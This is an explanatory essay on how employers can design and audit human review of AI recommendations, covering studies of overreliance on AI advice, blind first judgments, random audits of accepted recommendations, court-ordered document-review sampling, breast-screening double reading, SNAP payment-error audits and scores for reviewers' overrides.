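The AI alone was right 94% of the time, so the radiologists who judged first would have done better by deferring to it more often. On the findings with the most reliable ground truth, they were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its answers from the start. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse (94% compared with 96%). Having already committed to a judgment, they also seemed less troubled by disagreeing with the AI. When they reported a finding that the AI had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 6% of the time, compared with 11% in the other group.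 Employers who want disagreements to get a second look may have to require it.

With only 19 participants, the study could easily have missed moderate differences in accuracy or time. The radiologists also knew that no dog's treatment depended on their answers. The form preset every answer to "no", so an untouched box counted as a first judgment. This probably matters little for an obvious finding, but some of the recorded judgments may not reflect any thought, so an employer should leave the boxes empty.

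### Advice on request or only after a disagreement

Showing the recommendation in only some cases might save time and leave reviewers more independent. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. Nobody told them its accuracy, but they knew the best 10% of performers would earn a bonus.

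In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer automatically for half of the pairs and could ask to see it for the other half. They asked in only 26.5% of those cases. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. When the AI was right, people did slightly worse if they had to ask, because they often went without good advice. When it was wrong, they did slightly better if they had to ask, but this difference was not statistically clear. They followed advice more readily when they had asked for it, presumably because they asked when they were unsure. An employer therefore can't assume that a reviewer who asks for help will examine the answer critically.

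In a follow-up, 77 people always saw the AI's yes-or-no answer and could ask for a score of how similar the faces were. They asked in 12.6% of cases, and in those cases they followed the AI less often than usual, even when it was right. People seem to request a recommendation when they are undecided, and more detail when they already doubt the recommendation.

The last experiment showed the AI's answer only if it contradicted the participant's own. Each of 86 people judged 40 pairs this way. The published percentages make it possible to reconstruct the log:

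| | AI right (3,182 cases) | AI wrong (258 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer agreed with the AI | 2,844 | 66 |
| Disagreed, then switched | 200 | 31 |
| Disagreed and held firm | 138 | 161 |

The first answers were right 88.3% of the time and the final ones 93.2%, slightly above the AI's 92.5%. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 59% of the time if it was right and 16% of the time if it was wrong, so they could partly tell good advice from bad. When the same people saw the AI's answer from the start, they were right 92.3% of the time, which was not significantly different.

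Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed and selective advice can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance. The evidence for reduced overreliance is doubtful when advice is shown only after a disagreement. The share of cases in which people saw wrong advice and accepted it fell from 2.12% to 0.9%, but the lower figure covers only the 31 cases in which people switched to the AI's wrong answer. In another 66, they had already made the same mistake as the AI, so no message appeared. Counting both, people ended up agreeing with a wrong AI in 2.82% of cases, more than when they saw its answer from the start. The researchers acknowledge this and note that the design does better if those 66 cases are left out. But leaving them out makes the comparison uneven, because the people who saw every answer also had to judge the most confusing faces.

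The 66 cases also show that people and machines tend to fail on the same material. People's first answers were wrong for 10.6% of the pairs that the AI got right, but for 25.6% of those it got wrong. A calculation that treats human and AI errors as independent would therefore underestimate the number of shared errors.

A reviewer with the same habits would make decisions less accurate in the invented caseload, where the system is more accurate. The reviewer's first judgments would conflict with about 1,041 right recommendations and 149 wrong ones. The reviewer would keep the first judgment in 425 of the cases where the system was right and 125 of those where it was wrong. In total, 95.0% of the final decisions would be right, compared with 98.0% for the system alone. This result depends heavily on how often the reviewer defers, and people might defer more to a system they knew to be so accurate.

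### Changing when advice arrives and how much it contains

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, tested the timing of algorithmic advice in a task that people find very hard. Participants watched clips from the British game show *Golden Balls*. Two contestants talk, then each secretly chooses to split a prize or try to steal all of it. Almost everyone promises to split, but 46% steal. In the first experiment, participants guessed the contestants' choices correctly 53.5% of the time, compared with 65.6% for an algorithm that used facial expressions, speech and other details.

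In the second experiment, 597 people watched 20 clips each. Before four of the clips, one group saw a flag with an algorithm's prediction that the contestant was very likely to split or very likely to steal. Another group saw the flags after watching, and a third saw none. Three out of four flags were correct.

| | No flag | Flag before the clip | Flag after the clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of stealing, "very likely to split" | 37.4% | 26.7% | 36.3% |
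| Estimated chance of stealing, "very likely to steal" | 43.7% | 64.7% | 52.5% |
| Correct guesses, "very likely to split" | 62.7% | 66.6% | 62.6% |
| Correct guesses, "very likely to steal" | 40.7% | 60.9% | 46.9% |

The early flags changed people's estimates much more than the late ones, and only the early flags clearly improved accuracy. The instructions asked people who saw the late flags to think about a first guess but did not require them to record it, so people may hold on to a view even if they have never written it down. When an employer's system is much better than its staff, the staff may therefore make too little use of advice that arrives late.

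Hiding part of the recommendation can make people use it better. In *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025), 149 loan specialists decided whether to approve real loan applications and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. An AI estimated each applicant's chance of repaying on time. Depending on the condition, the specialists saw no estimate, the exact percentage, or only whether the percentage was above a cutoff of 30%, 50% or 70%.

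The specialists made the right decision 74% of the time with the 50% cutoff, 70% with the exact percentage, and 68% without AI. The other two cutoffs did not help. The 50% cutoff's advantage over the exact percentage shrank to about 3 points after adjustment for differences between the applications. The simpler message also saved about three seconds per decision.

This is probably because the specialists gave their own impressions too much weight. Someone who leans toward refusing an applicant may dismiss a score of 55%. If the specialist is told only that the score is above 50%, it could be 55% or 95%, so there is more reason to approve. Dreyfuss and Hoong show mathematically that the best cutoff is usually close to the score at which someone with only the AI's estimate would switch from refusing to approving. That score is 50% when correct approvals and correct refusals earn equal rewards.

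Coarser advice compensates for distrust of a good system, but does not make people better at catching its errors. The AI had all the information the specialists had, and following it every time would have been correct in 82% of decisions. The specialists lost accuracy by disagreeing with it, so a design that made them disagree less was bound to appear effective.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied people who had information that the AI lacked. Participants checked factual statements and could search the web, while the AI, GPT-4o, could not. When the AI's advice was a three-level message, like a traffic light, an estimated 73.2% of answers were correct, compared with 73.5% when it was the exact probability. Simplifying the advice barely reduced accuracy in this study, but did not improve it.

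Dreyfuss and Hoong also showed specialists the AI's signal before the application in a random tenth of cases. In a random tenth, the specialists skipped the estimate they usually made before seeing the second piece of information. Neither change systematically affected their decisions. A modest effect could have gone undetected in such small groups, but the result gives some reason to doubt that timing matters as much in every job as it did for the game-show clips.

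### When giving way is reasonable

Many researchers describe the influence of an early recommendation as anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a starting value. In the classic experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a rigged wheel and then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%.

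A recommendation from a good system carries information about the case, unlike the wheel's number in the question about Africa. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, therefore argues that following such advice is not in itself a bias. He criticizes a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, who told participants that an AI was 85% accurate, arranged the practice questions to match, and then gave them an AI that was right only about 60% of the time. Participants with AI advice did worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong, and the researchers attributed this to anchoring. Collins replies that the participants had good reason to trust the AI, and that those with advice did much better whenever it was right. The designs that made people reject more bad advice also made them reject more good advice, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

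A short calculation shows when a reviewer should give way. Suppose the reviewer is confident in a yes-or-no answer with probability c, the system is right in such cases with probability a, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, the probability that the reviewer is right is

$$\frac{c\,(1-a)}{c\,(1-a) + (1-c)\,a}$$

When a reviewer who is 90% sure disagrees with a system that is right 98% of the time, the reviewer has only a 16% chance of being right. That chance exceeds one half only when the reviewer's confidence is higher than the system's accuracy, so the reviewer should hold firm only if more than 98% sure. The log should therefore include confidence. A reviewer who abandons an answer given with 60% confidence has probably behaved sensibly, even if the system later turns out to be wrong, but a reviewer who abandons an answer after finding a clear contradiction in the file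 has made a mistake.

The rule works only if reviewers know how sure they ought to be, and many do not. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. The participants gave the AI's estimates roughly the right weight but trusted their own information too much. In the face-matching experiment, people who rightly switched to the AI's answer were no more confident in their final answers than people who made mistakes. An employer can correct for this by comparing each reviewer's past confidence with how often the reviewer was right. If a reviewer has been right 80% of the time when "95% sure", the employer can treat that rating as 80%.

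Collins considers too much adjustment a more common problem than too little. He cites a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The review supports his view for average accuracy, but an organization may accept several wrongful overrides for each error caught if a missed error does far more harm than a wrongful override. The organization can use the two-step log to track that ratio.

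### Token and exaggerated answers

The log is useful only if reviewers think about their first judgments, and a busy reviewer has little reason to think hard about an answer that they can change a moment later. Suppose the system recommends approval in 9,000 of 10,000 cases. A reviewer could enter "approve" every time without reading anything and then accept every recommendation. The log would show 9,000 independent agreements and 1,000 changes of mind, nearly all of them for the better. An employer who looked only at these totals would think the reviewer was thoughtful and open to good advice.

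If a reviewer enters a first answer without judging the case, very short times on that step or answers that never vary would reveal it. Seeded cases provide a stronger check if the employer scores the first answer as well as the final one. A reviewer who knows the system well could still guess what it will recommend, which takes less work than judging the case and looks like independent agreement. Seeded cases can expose this only if they include errors that the reviewer would not expect from the system.

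Rewards can make reviewers' answers worse. If an employer praises reviewers for learning from the system, they can enter a wrong first answer on purpose and then correct it. If it praises them for independence, they can refuse to change answers they no longer believe.

Reviewers are tempted to exaggerate when the employer combines their judgment with the system's, a danger Agarwal and colleagues also mention. Suppose a loan officer thinks an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying, the system says 20%, and the bank approves loans when the average of the two estimates is above 50%. If the officer answers honestly, the average is 45% and the bank refuses the loan. If the officer claims the chance is 95%, the average rises to 57.5% and the bank approves it.

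A suitable scoring rule penalizes exaggeration. One such rule sets the penalty at the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the applicant repays and 0 otherwise. If the true chance of repayment is 70%, an officer who says 70% can expect a penalty of 0.21, and one who says 95% can expect 0.27. But an officer who cares more about getting the loan approved than about the penalty would still exaggerate. The bank can remove this temptation by using the first judgments only to evaluate its reviewers and its system, not to decide the case.

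### What blind judgments cost and when they add little

Blind judgments add a lot of time if reviewers would otherwise only glance at the recommendation. Suppose a glance takes 10 seconds and a full judgment takes three minutes. Reviewing 10,000 cases would then take 500 hours instead of 28, and the employer would be paying people to do most of the work the system was supposed to save. Fogliato and colleagues found no such increase, but their radiologists examined the whole image in both groups. The extra time therefore partly reflects how little the reviewers checked before.

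An employer can limit the time this takes to about 75 hours by hiding the recommendation in only a random tenth of cases. The reviewers would know which cases these were and might take more care with them. Even so, the employer could compare how often they disagree with a hidden recommendation and how often they override a visible one. A large gap would show that seeing the recommendation influences reviewers, but not whether it improves their decisions. A tenth of the invented caseload would contain only about 20 wrong recommendations, too few to estimate a hit rate precisely unless the employer added seeded cases.

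Agarwal and colleagues question whether collecting people's own assessments improves decisions at all when an organization can let the AI decide some cases alone. They had 1,501 people check 30 statements each and used the results to estimate how accurate different arrangements would be:

| Arrangement | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's estimate | 67.3% |
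| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything with the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| AI decides the clear cases, people the rest without its estimate | 74.8% |
| AI decides the clear cases, people the rest with its estimate | 75.1% |

In the last arrangement, the AI decides a case alone if it puts the probability that a statement is true below 33% or above 69%. A second experiment with new participants tested five arrangements, and all the results were within 1.6 percentage points of the estimates. The researchers also calculated the best accuracy possible from combining people's assessments with the AI's in every case, and it was no better than the accuracy from dividing the cases between people and the AI.

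This is a good argument against asking for a first judgment in every case just to improve accuracy. It is less decisive against blind judgments, because the calculation used assessments people made while they could see the AI's estimate. It also does not apply where the law or the employer requires a person to make every decision, and it leaves out the value of knowing who notices errors. The argument gets stronger as AI improves. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, even the best division of cases would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

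The same estimates suggest that blind judgments would have the smallest drawbacks in uncertain cases. Once the AI had taken the clear cases, hiding its estimate from the people who handled the rest lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Those people have to think about the uncertain cases anyway, so recording their judgments first would take very little extra time and would show the employer what they believed before the system could influence them.

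## Auditing a random sample of agreements

Reviewer C missed 80 of the system's errors, 50 of them because C made the same mistake as the system. Blind first judgments cannot expose those 50, and without such judgments all 80 are hidden among the 9,840 recommendations that C accepted.

Disagreements are a natural place to look for mistakes, because there are few of them and someone must be wrong. *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography* (Batohi, Rahim and colleagues, 2013) examined 57 cancers on which two readers had disagreed, out of 670 that a screening program had detected. The audit could show what one reader tends to overlook, but it could not include cancers that both readers overlooked, because the program had not detected them.

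Checking only overrides also gives reviewers a reason to accept recommendations they are unsure about, since accepting them avoids blame. If the employer in the invented caseload checked every override, it would find 180 mistakes by B, 40 by C and none by A, even though A let all 200 errors through. An agreement audit checks a random sample of accepted recommendations, so reviewers also risk blame for accepting a wrong one.

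### What selective checks fail to teach

Selective checking can also mislead people about the system itself. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, by de Véricourt and Gurkan, models a doctor who decides with a machine's help whether to perform biopsies. The doctor does not know whether the machine's judgment is better or worse than their own, and updates their belief about this only when a biopsy shows who was right. The abstract calls this "verification bias". The unchecked cases here are those without a biopsy, which are not quite the same as those in which doctor and machine agree, but the problem is similar.

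A hypothetical example shows how the bias works. A machine gives the right answer for 90% of patients, whether or not they have cancer. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have cancer. The machine flags 90 of them, along with 90 of the 900 healthy patients. A doctor who biopsies everyone it flags performs 180 biopsies and finds that it was right only half the time. The doctor never learns that it also correctly cleared 810 healthy patients, and so trusts it less and less.

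Trust later recovers because a doctor who no longer follows the machine biopsies patients on their own suspicion, including some the machine would have cleared, and finds that the machine was right about 90% of them. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the disease is rare enough (below about 33% of patients in this example), the doctor's belief that the machine is better swings back and forth forever.

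If most patients are sick, a doctor may become permanently convinced that the worse machine is the better one. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 patients have the disease. The worse machine flags 560 of them and 60 healthy patients, so about 90% of the biopsies confirm its answer, and the doctor never learns about the 240 sick patients it missed. In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know*, de Véricourt says that people may override algorithms for this reason, and not only because they distrust machines.

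The doctor would reach the right conclusion after seeing the truth in every case. Checking a random sample of the patients who were not biopsied takes less work, but the doctor has to weight the sample correctly. In the first example, a random tenth of the 820 cleared patients would contain about 81 whom the machine rightly cleared and one whom it missed. Adding these to the 180 biopsies without weighting would give 171 right answers out of 262, or 65%, and make the machine look like the worse one. Each sampled patient represents ten, so the 81 correct clearances count as 810. Together with the 90 right answers among the biopsies, they give the correct total of 900 out of 1,000.

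### How to run the audit

US courts have written detailed instructions for this kind of audit. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents, which its lawyers may have to pick out of millions with the help of software. Magistrate Judge Gilbert (2018), in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, told parties that use such software to draw three random samples:

- 500 documents that the review had identified as relevant
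- 500 documents that human reviewers had marked as irrelevant
- 2,000 documents that the software had excluded, so that nobody had read them

The party then mixes all 3,000 together. A lawyer who knows the case judges each one without learning which group it came from or how anyone had classified it before.

An employer can copy this by mixing some overridden recommendations with the accepted ones and hiding both the recommendation and the reviewer's decision from the auditor. An auditor who knew that every case was an agreement would expect nearly all of them to be right, and might check them no more carefully than the reviewer did. The employer should also draw the sample after the reviewer has finished, so that nobody knows during the review which cases will be audited.

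To estimate the total number of missed errors, the employer weights each one the auditor finds by the inverse of its chance of selection:

$$\text{estimated missed errors} = \sum_i \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

The sum covers the audited agreements found to be wrong, and π is the probability that the employer selected the case for audit. In an audit of 300 of C's 9,840 agreements, π is about 3%, so each missed error the auditor finds represents about 33. Gilbert's order also scales up the results from each sample to the size of its group.

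Auditors also make mistakes, and these matter more when real errors are rare. An auditor who objects to 1% of sound decisions would wrongly flag about three of 300 agreements by C, which is more than the number of real errors. A second expert should therefore confirm each alleged error before it counts against anyone.

### How many agreements to audit

C's agreements contain 80 errors, a rate of 0.81%. An audit of 300 agreements would find about 2.4 errors on average, and roughly 9% of the time it would find none. Even if the true rate were 1%, or about 98 missed errors, the audit would find none about 5% of the time, so finding none would not show that C had missed almost nothing.

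Comparing reviewers is harder still. A's agreements have an error rate of 2.0%, so an audit of 300 would find six errors on average. But in about one comparison in seven, the audits would, by chance, find at least as many errors for C as for A. The employer would need to audit about 1,500 agreements for each reviewer to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between them. At three minutes per case, that takes 75 hours per reviewer instead of 15.

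The employer can find more errors with the same effort by auditing risky cases more often. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* gives an idea of how well software can identify risky cases. The 10% of examinations the AI scored as riskiest included 38% of the interval cancers, which are cancers found between screenings.

The next table applies this to C's agreements. In the second and third rows, the employer takes 150 cases from the riskiest tenth and 150 from the rest.

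| Audit of 300 agreements | Errors found on average | Standard error of the estimated total (true total: 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 2.4 | 50 |
| Riskiest tenth contains 38% of the missed errors | 5.5 | 55 |
| Riskiest tenth contains 80% of the missed errors | 10.0 | 35 |

With a risk score as good as the one in the mammography study, the auditor finds more than twice as many errors, but the estimate of the total gets slightly worse. Each error found in the riskiest tenth stands for about seven errors, while each one found in the rest stands for 59, so finding one more or one fewer among the rest changes the estimate a lot. Risk weighting improves this estimate only if the score is very good or the employer shifts fewer of the audits to the risky group.

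The employer should also give every agreement some chance of being selected. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study in which radiologists discuss every examination that either of two readers found suspicious, plus those that an AI gives its highest risk score. Discussing the high-scoring examinations can catch cancers that both readers missed, but it can't show how many they missed among examinations with lower scores. Reviewers who knew of such a rule could also stop checking low-risk cases without being caught.

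### When an audit makes checking worthwhile

An audit gives a reviewer who cares only about money and effort a reason to check if

$$a \times \Delta \times F > c$$

Here a is the probability that the employer audits the case, Δ is how much checking lowers the chance that the reviewer misses an error in it, F is what the reviewer loses if an auditor finds a missed error, and c is the cost of checking. A reviewer who doesn't check saves c for certain and loses F only if the employer audits the case and it contains an error that checking would have caught.

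Δ shrinks as errors become rarer. In the example from Yin and colleagues' model, an effort of 0.8 costs 0.32 per case and catches 80% of errors. Since 2% of recommendations are wrong, Δ is 0.016. With an audit rate of 3%, F must exceed about 667 to make an effort of 0.8 better for the reviewer than none, but at that level an effort of 0.4 would be better still. To make 0.8 the best choice, F has to be 1,333. This is the earlier deduction of 40 per missed error divided by 0.03, since the employer now learns of only 3% of missed errors. If the system's error rate fell to 0.2%, F would have to be ten times as large.

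Such large deductions fail if the reviewer has too little pay to lose. In the earlier example, the employer paid 5,000 for the whole caseload and stopped deducting at zero. With deductions of 1,333, four discoveries would use up all the pay. A reviewer who checked nothing could expect six discoveries but would lose nothing more after the fourth. The reviewer would then do best with an effort of only about 0.2, which catches 40 errors instead of 160.

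The employer could restore the incentive by doubling the pay to 10,000, which would raise the average cost after deductions from 0.34 to 0.84 per case. It could also keep the pay the same and audit 30% of agreements with a deduction of 133. That would take an auditor nearly 150 hours, compared with 15 for the smaller audit. Seeded cases do not require this work because the employer already knows their answers.

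The condition also assumes that more effort would have revealed the error. If nobody could reasonably have seen the error, Δ is zero and a penalty only punishes bad luck. An employer can reduce this unfairness by counting an error only if a blind auditor finds it with the information the reviewer had at the time.

### Why payment for agreeing with colleagues needs more checks

Audits are expensive, so an employer might instead give the same cases to two reviewers and pay them when their answers match. This is a form of "peer prediction", which rewards people by comparing their answers. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, studied the idea for students who grade each other's essays. Instead of reading an essay carefully, a student can judge it by its length and spelling with almost no effort. If all the students do this, their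 grades match and they all collect the reward.

Gao and colleagues prove that no scheme based only on people's answers can rule out everyone using an easy cue in every setting, unless its designer knows in advance how the answers should be distributed. When careful work takes effort, there are always settings in which everyone would be better off if they all used the easy cue.

A system's recommendation is an ideal cue of this kind, because it takes no effort to read and every reviewer sees the same one. Two reviewers who accepted every recommendation would always agree, while two who worked independently with C's hit rate and false-alarm rate would disagree in about 176 of the 10,000 cases. Paying reviewers to agree with each other would therefore reward them for checking less. Some schemes subtract the agreement expected by chance. This stops reviewers from profiting by approving every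 case, but not by copying the recommendation, because the recommendation varies from case to case.

An employer could combine the two methods by comparing some answers with a trusted expert's and the rest with a colleague's. Gao and colleagues compared this combination with a simpler rule that pays people for matching the expert when a case is checked and pays a fixed amount otherwise. For every peer-prediction scheme they examined, the simpler rule needed no more checks than the combination. It also made careful work the best choice whatever the other reviewers did. Under the combination, the checks have to offset the incentive to agree with a colleague. If C's colleague accepted everything, C would lose the agreement payment in all 160 cases that C overrode.

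Their result concerns the number of checks, not the size of the rewards, because a teacher can give grades and points for free. So it does not solve the problem of reviewers with too little pay to lose. They report that a peer-grading system with spot checks worked well in a large class over three years. This is some evidence from practice, though the graders were students and no machine advised them.

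*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) gives a more favorable view of peer prediction. It proposes a scale on which 0 means that a scheme does no better than paying people at random, and 1 means that it does as well as checking every answer against the truth. A high-scoring scheme could save money where experts cost much more than ordinary workers. Savings are unlikely where all reviewers see the same recommendation before they answer. Paying reviewers for agreeing with one another might work better if they made their first judgments before seeing the recommendation.

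### Discarded documents in lawsuits

Lawyers call the documents that a search leaves behind the "null set", and the relevant share of them the "elusion rate". In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), a drug-pricing dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois approved a random sample of the null set. The drug company objected that sampling would be costly but offered no evidence. The court remarked that parties "would rather not know" what they have missed, especially when finding out costs money and could harm their case. An employer may be just as reluctant to audit agreements.

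The sample had to be large enough for a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence, which takes about 2,400 documents. That margin is for the worst case, a rate near 50%, and would be useless for an error rate like C's. At a rate of 0.81%, the same sample gives a margin of less than 0.4 points.

A later case shows how easily people misread a low rate. In *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, the court official Favro considered a sample of 2,397 discarded emails, two of which were relevant. That rate of 0.08% implied about 530 relevant documents in a null set of 662,502. Because the sample contained only two relevant emails, the true number could plausibly have been anywhere from 70 to 2,000. One new search term then turned up 28 relevant documents, none of them in the sample.

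Favro took this as a reason to doubt the sample, but a random sample of that size would miss all 28 documents about nine times out of ten, and 28 is well below the estimated 530. The sample was suited to estimating how many documents remained, not to finding particular ones as the search term did. Favro was right that a low elusion rate alone proves little. Favro's example of a benchmark that parties might agree on is 2%, which is exactly the error rate of Reviewer A's acceptances, even though A catches no errors.

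Gilbert's order avoids this mistake by also estimating recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found, which corresponds to a reviewer's hit rate. The order describes recall of 70% to 80% as consistent with a good review, but also requires the parties to consider how important the missed documents are. If too many important ones remain, the review has to continue, so the party has something to lose from careless work. But these orders only provide for measuring errors, and do not test whether reviewers work more carefully when they expect an audit.

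### Cancers that both readers missed

In breast screening, some of the errors that two readers share are discovered later. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, two radiologists independently read the mammograms of each of 99,013 women. Screening detected 704 cancers, and another 162 were found in the following two years.

Not all of those 162 were mistakes, because some cancers are invisible at screening or grow afterwards. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier images of 119 interval cancers from a Swiss program and judged that 37 (31%) had shown signs of cancer. If the same share applied to the 162, the two radiologists would both have missed about 50 visible cancers among the roughly 95,000 women they did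 not recall, or one in 1,900. An audit of 300 such agreements would find no missed cancers about 85% of the time.

The share of cancers counted as visible depends on how strictly the second group of radiologists judges. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists classified 17% of 46 interval cancers as missed and another 22% as showing minimal but significant signs. They knew that these women had developed cancer, and that knowledge makes a faint shadow look more suspicious than it would in routine screening. A blind auditor would see the images mixed with those of healthy women.

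An employer could estimate shared errors from disagreements instead of auditing agreements, but an estimate that assumes independent mistakes is probably too low, as in the face-matching experiment. *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* describes a trial in Oslo in which 71 of the 227 cancers detected by screening with 3D mammograms had been missed by one of the two readers. If the readers' mistakes were independent, each would miss about 19% of cancers and both would miss about 3%, or eight cancers. But when radiologists later reviewed 51 interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, they found 13 that should have prompted action. Chance or hindsight could explain part of the gap.

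In the Oslo data, there was also one group of cancers that only one reader had caught, and nearly half of the readers who missed them had spent less time than was usual for images without cancer. Haste may have caused some of these misses, and if so, a reason to slow down could help. But the study did not vary how closely anyone checked the readers' work, so it can't show whether audits would have that effect.

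### Food-aid cases that nobody flagged

An agency that investigates only the cases its software flags as risky learns little about the others, so it needs randomly chosen cases for comparison. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, has a large random sample. Chohlas-Wood (2026) explains in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* that each state draws a random sample of recipients every month. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the recipients again and work out the correct payment. In the 2024 fiscal year, they counted a payment as an error if it was wrong by more than $56.

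From October 2027, a state where these audits find payment errors of at least 6% of benefits must pay at least 5% of its benefit costs, which could amount to hundreds of millions of dollars a year. States have responded by improving training, clarifying instructions and using risk models to choose cases for review, but some have considered restricting eligibility or leaving the program. An audit penalty can evidently change what an organization does, though not always by making its decisions more accurate. Because this penalty falls on the state, its effect is little evidence of how an individual caseworker would respond to a personal penalty.

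Chohlas-Wood used the audit records to simulate an AI tool that flags possible mistakes before a state pays benefits. The simulated tool flagged 80% of the errors that the documents could reveal, but missed all the errors that left no trace in them, such as income from a job the household never mentioned. Staff either checked only the AI's flags, searched cases in order of a risk score, or did both, checking the flags first and then searching unflagged cases.

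| Method | States brought below 6%, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Check only the AI's flags | 19 |
| Search cases in order of risk | 25 |
| Check flags, then search unflagged cases | 26 |

Where both risk-based methods reached the target, the risk score alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination. Checking cases that the AI had passed made a large difference in some states. In Massachusetts, for example, the AI's flags alone left the error rate above 6%. The result depends on assumptions about what the AI can detect. Flags alone were enough in 14 of the 27 states (counting the District of Columbia as a state) under narrower assumptions, and in all 27 under broader ones.

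The simulated staff searched unflagged cases in order of risk, not at random, so their findings would not give an unbiased estimate of how many errors remained. They also never became complacent. Chohlas-Wood assumed staff would correct 80% of the real errors the AI flagged, and that each search of one part of an unflagged case had a 50% chance of correcting the errors there. Real staff might search less thoroughly after the AI finds nothing wrong. An agency could test whether audits prevent this by telling randomly chosen offices that it will audit more of their unflagged cases, then comparing how many seeded errors each office catches.

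## Scoring reviewers on the value of their overrides

An employer that audits agreements and checks overrides can estimate how often each reviewer produces each of the four outcomes, then turn those counts into a score. The same reviewer can look excellent under one scoring method and harmful under another.

### Four scores for the same reviewers

The table shows four scores for the three reviewers in the invented caseload of 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong. The last score appears twice, with different assumptions about the harm a missed error does.

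| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 0% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Share of overrides that are correct | No overrides | 40% | 75% |
| Share of system errors caught | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Net override value, equal costs | 0 | −60 | +80 |
| Net override value, missed error five times as costly | 0 | +420 | +560 |

B has the highest override rate, but that rate counts correct and incorrect overrides alike. The share of overrides that are correct separates B from C, but a reviewer could score 100% on it by overriding only the ten most obvious errors and accepting the other 190. The share of errors caught doesn't count incorrect overrides, so B and C tie on it.

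Net override value is the benefit of a reviewer's correct overrides minus the cost of the wrongful ones:

$$V = k\,n_{\text{correct}} - n_{\text{wrongful}}$$

k is the harm from a missed error divided by the harm from a wrongful override. A always scores zero because A never overrides the system. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, B does more harm than good. If a missed error is five times as harmful, B scores 5 × 120 − 180 = 420 and is far more useful than A. B overtakes A once k exceeds 1.5, which is B's 180 wrongful overrides divided by the 120 correct ones. C leads B by 140 at every value of k because they catch the same number of errors and C makes 140 fewer wrongful overrides.

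The ratio k also determines how sure a reviewer should be before objecting. An override is worthwhile if the probability that the recommendation is wrong exceeds 1/(1 + k), which is 50% when k is 1 and about 17% when k is 5. In an earlier example, C became more willing to object and caught 160 errors but made about 195 wrongful overrides. That change would lower C's score from +80 to −35 when k is 1, but raise it from 560 to 605 when k is 5. The employer should therefore set and announce the ratio before the work begins, because choosing it after seeing the results would let the employer decide whether B looks good or bad.

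Net override value leaves out the time spent on review. At three minutes per case, C would work more than six hours for each of the 80 additional right decisions.

### Scores based on the first judgment

An employer that records blind first judgments can also score how reviewers respond to advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two measures. Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the person's first judgment was wrong and the advice was right, and it is the share in which the person switched. Relative self-reliance covers cases in which the first judgment was right and the advice was wrong, and it is the share in which the person held firm. The hypothetical two-step log for Reviewer C gives

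$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{500}{500 + 40} = 92.6\%$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{120}{120 + 30} = 80\%$$

Both measures omit the 9,310 cases in which C's first judgment matched the recommendation, because nobody can tell whether C relied on the system or on C's own view. Those cases include the 50 errors that C and the system shared, so a reviewer could score 100% on both measures and still miss every shared error.

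Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person classified 16 reviews, saw an AI's answer after each one and could then change their own. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. For half the participants, the AI also highlighted the words that had influenced its answer.

| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
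|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Final answers that were right | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The researchers conclude that the highlighting did more than make people defer to the AI, because relative self-reliance did not fall significantly. The data are too imprecise to settle this, since their test result is consistent with a fall of as much as 10 percentage points, about as much as relative AI reliance rose.

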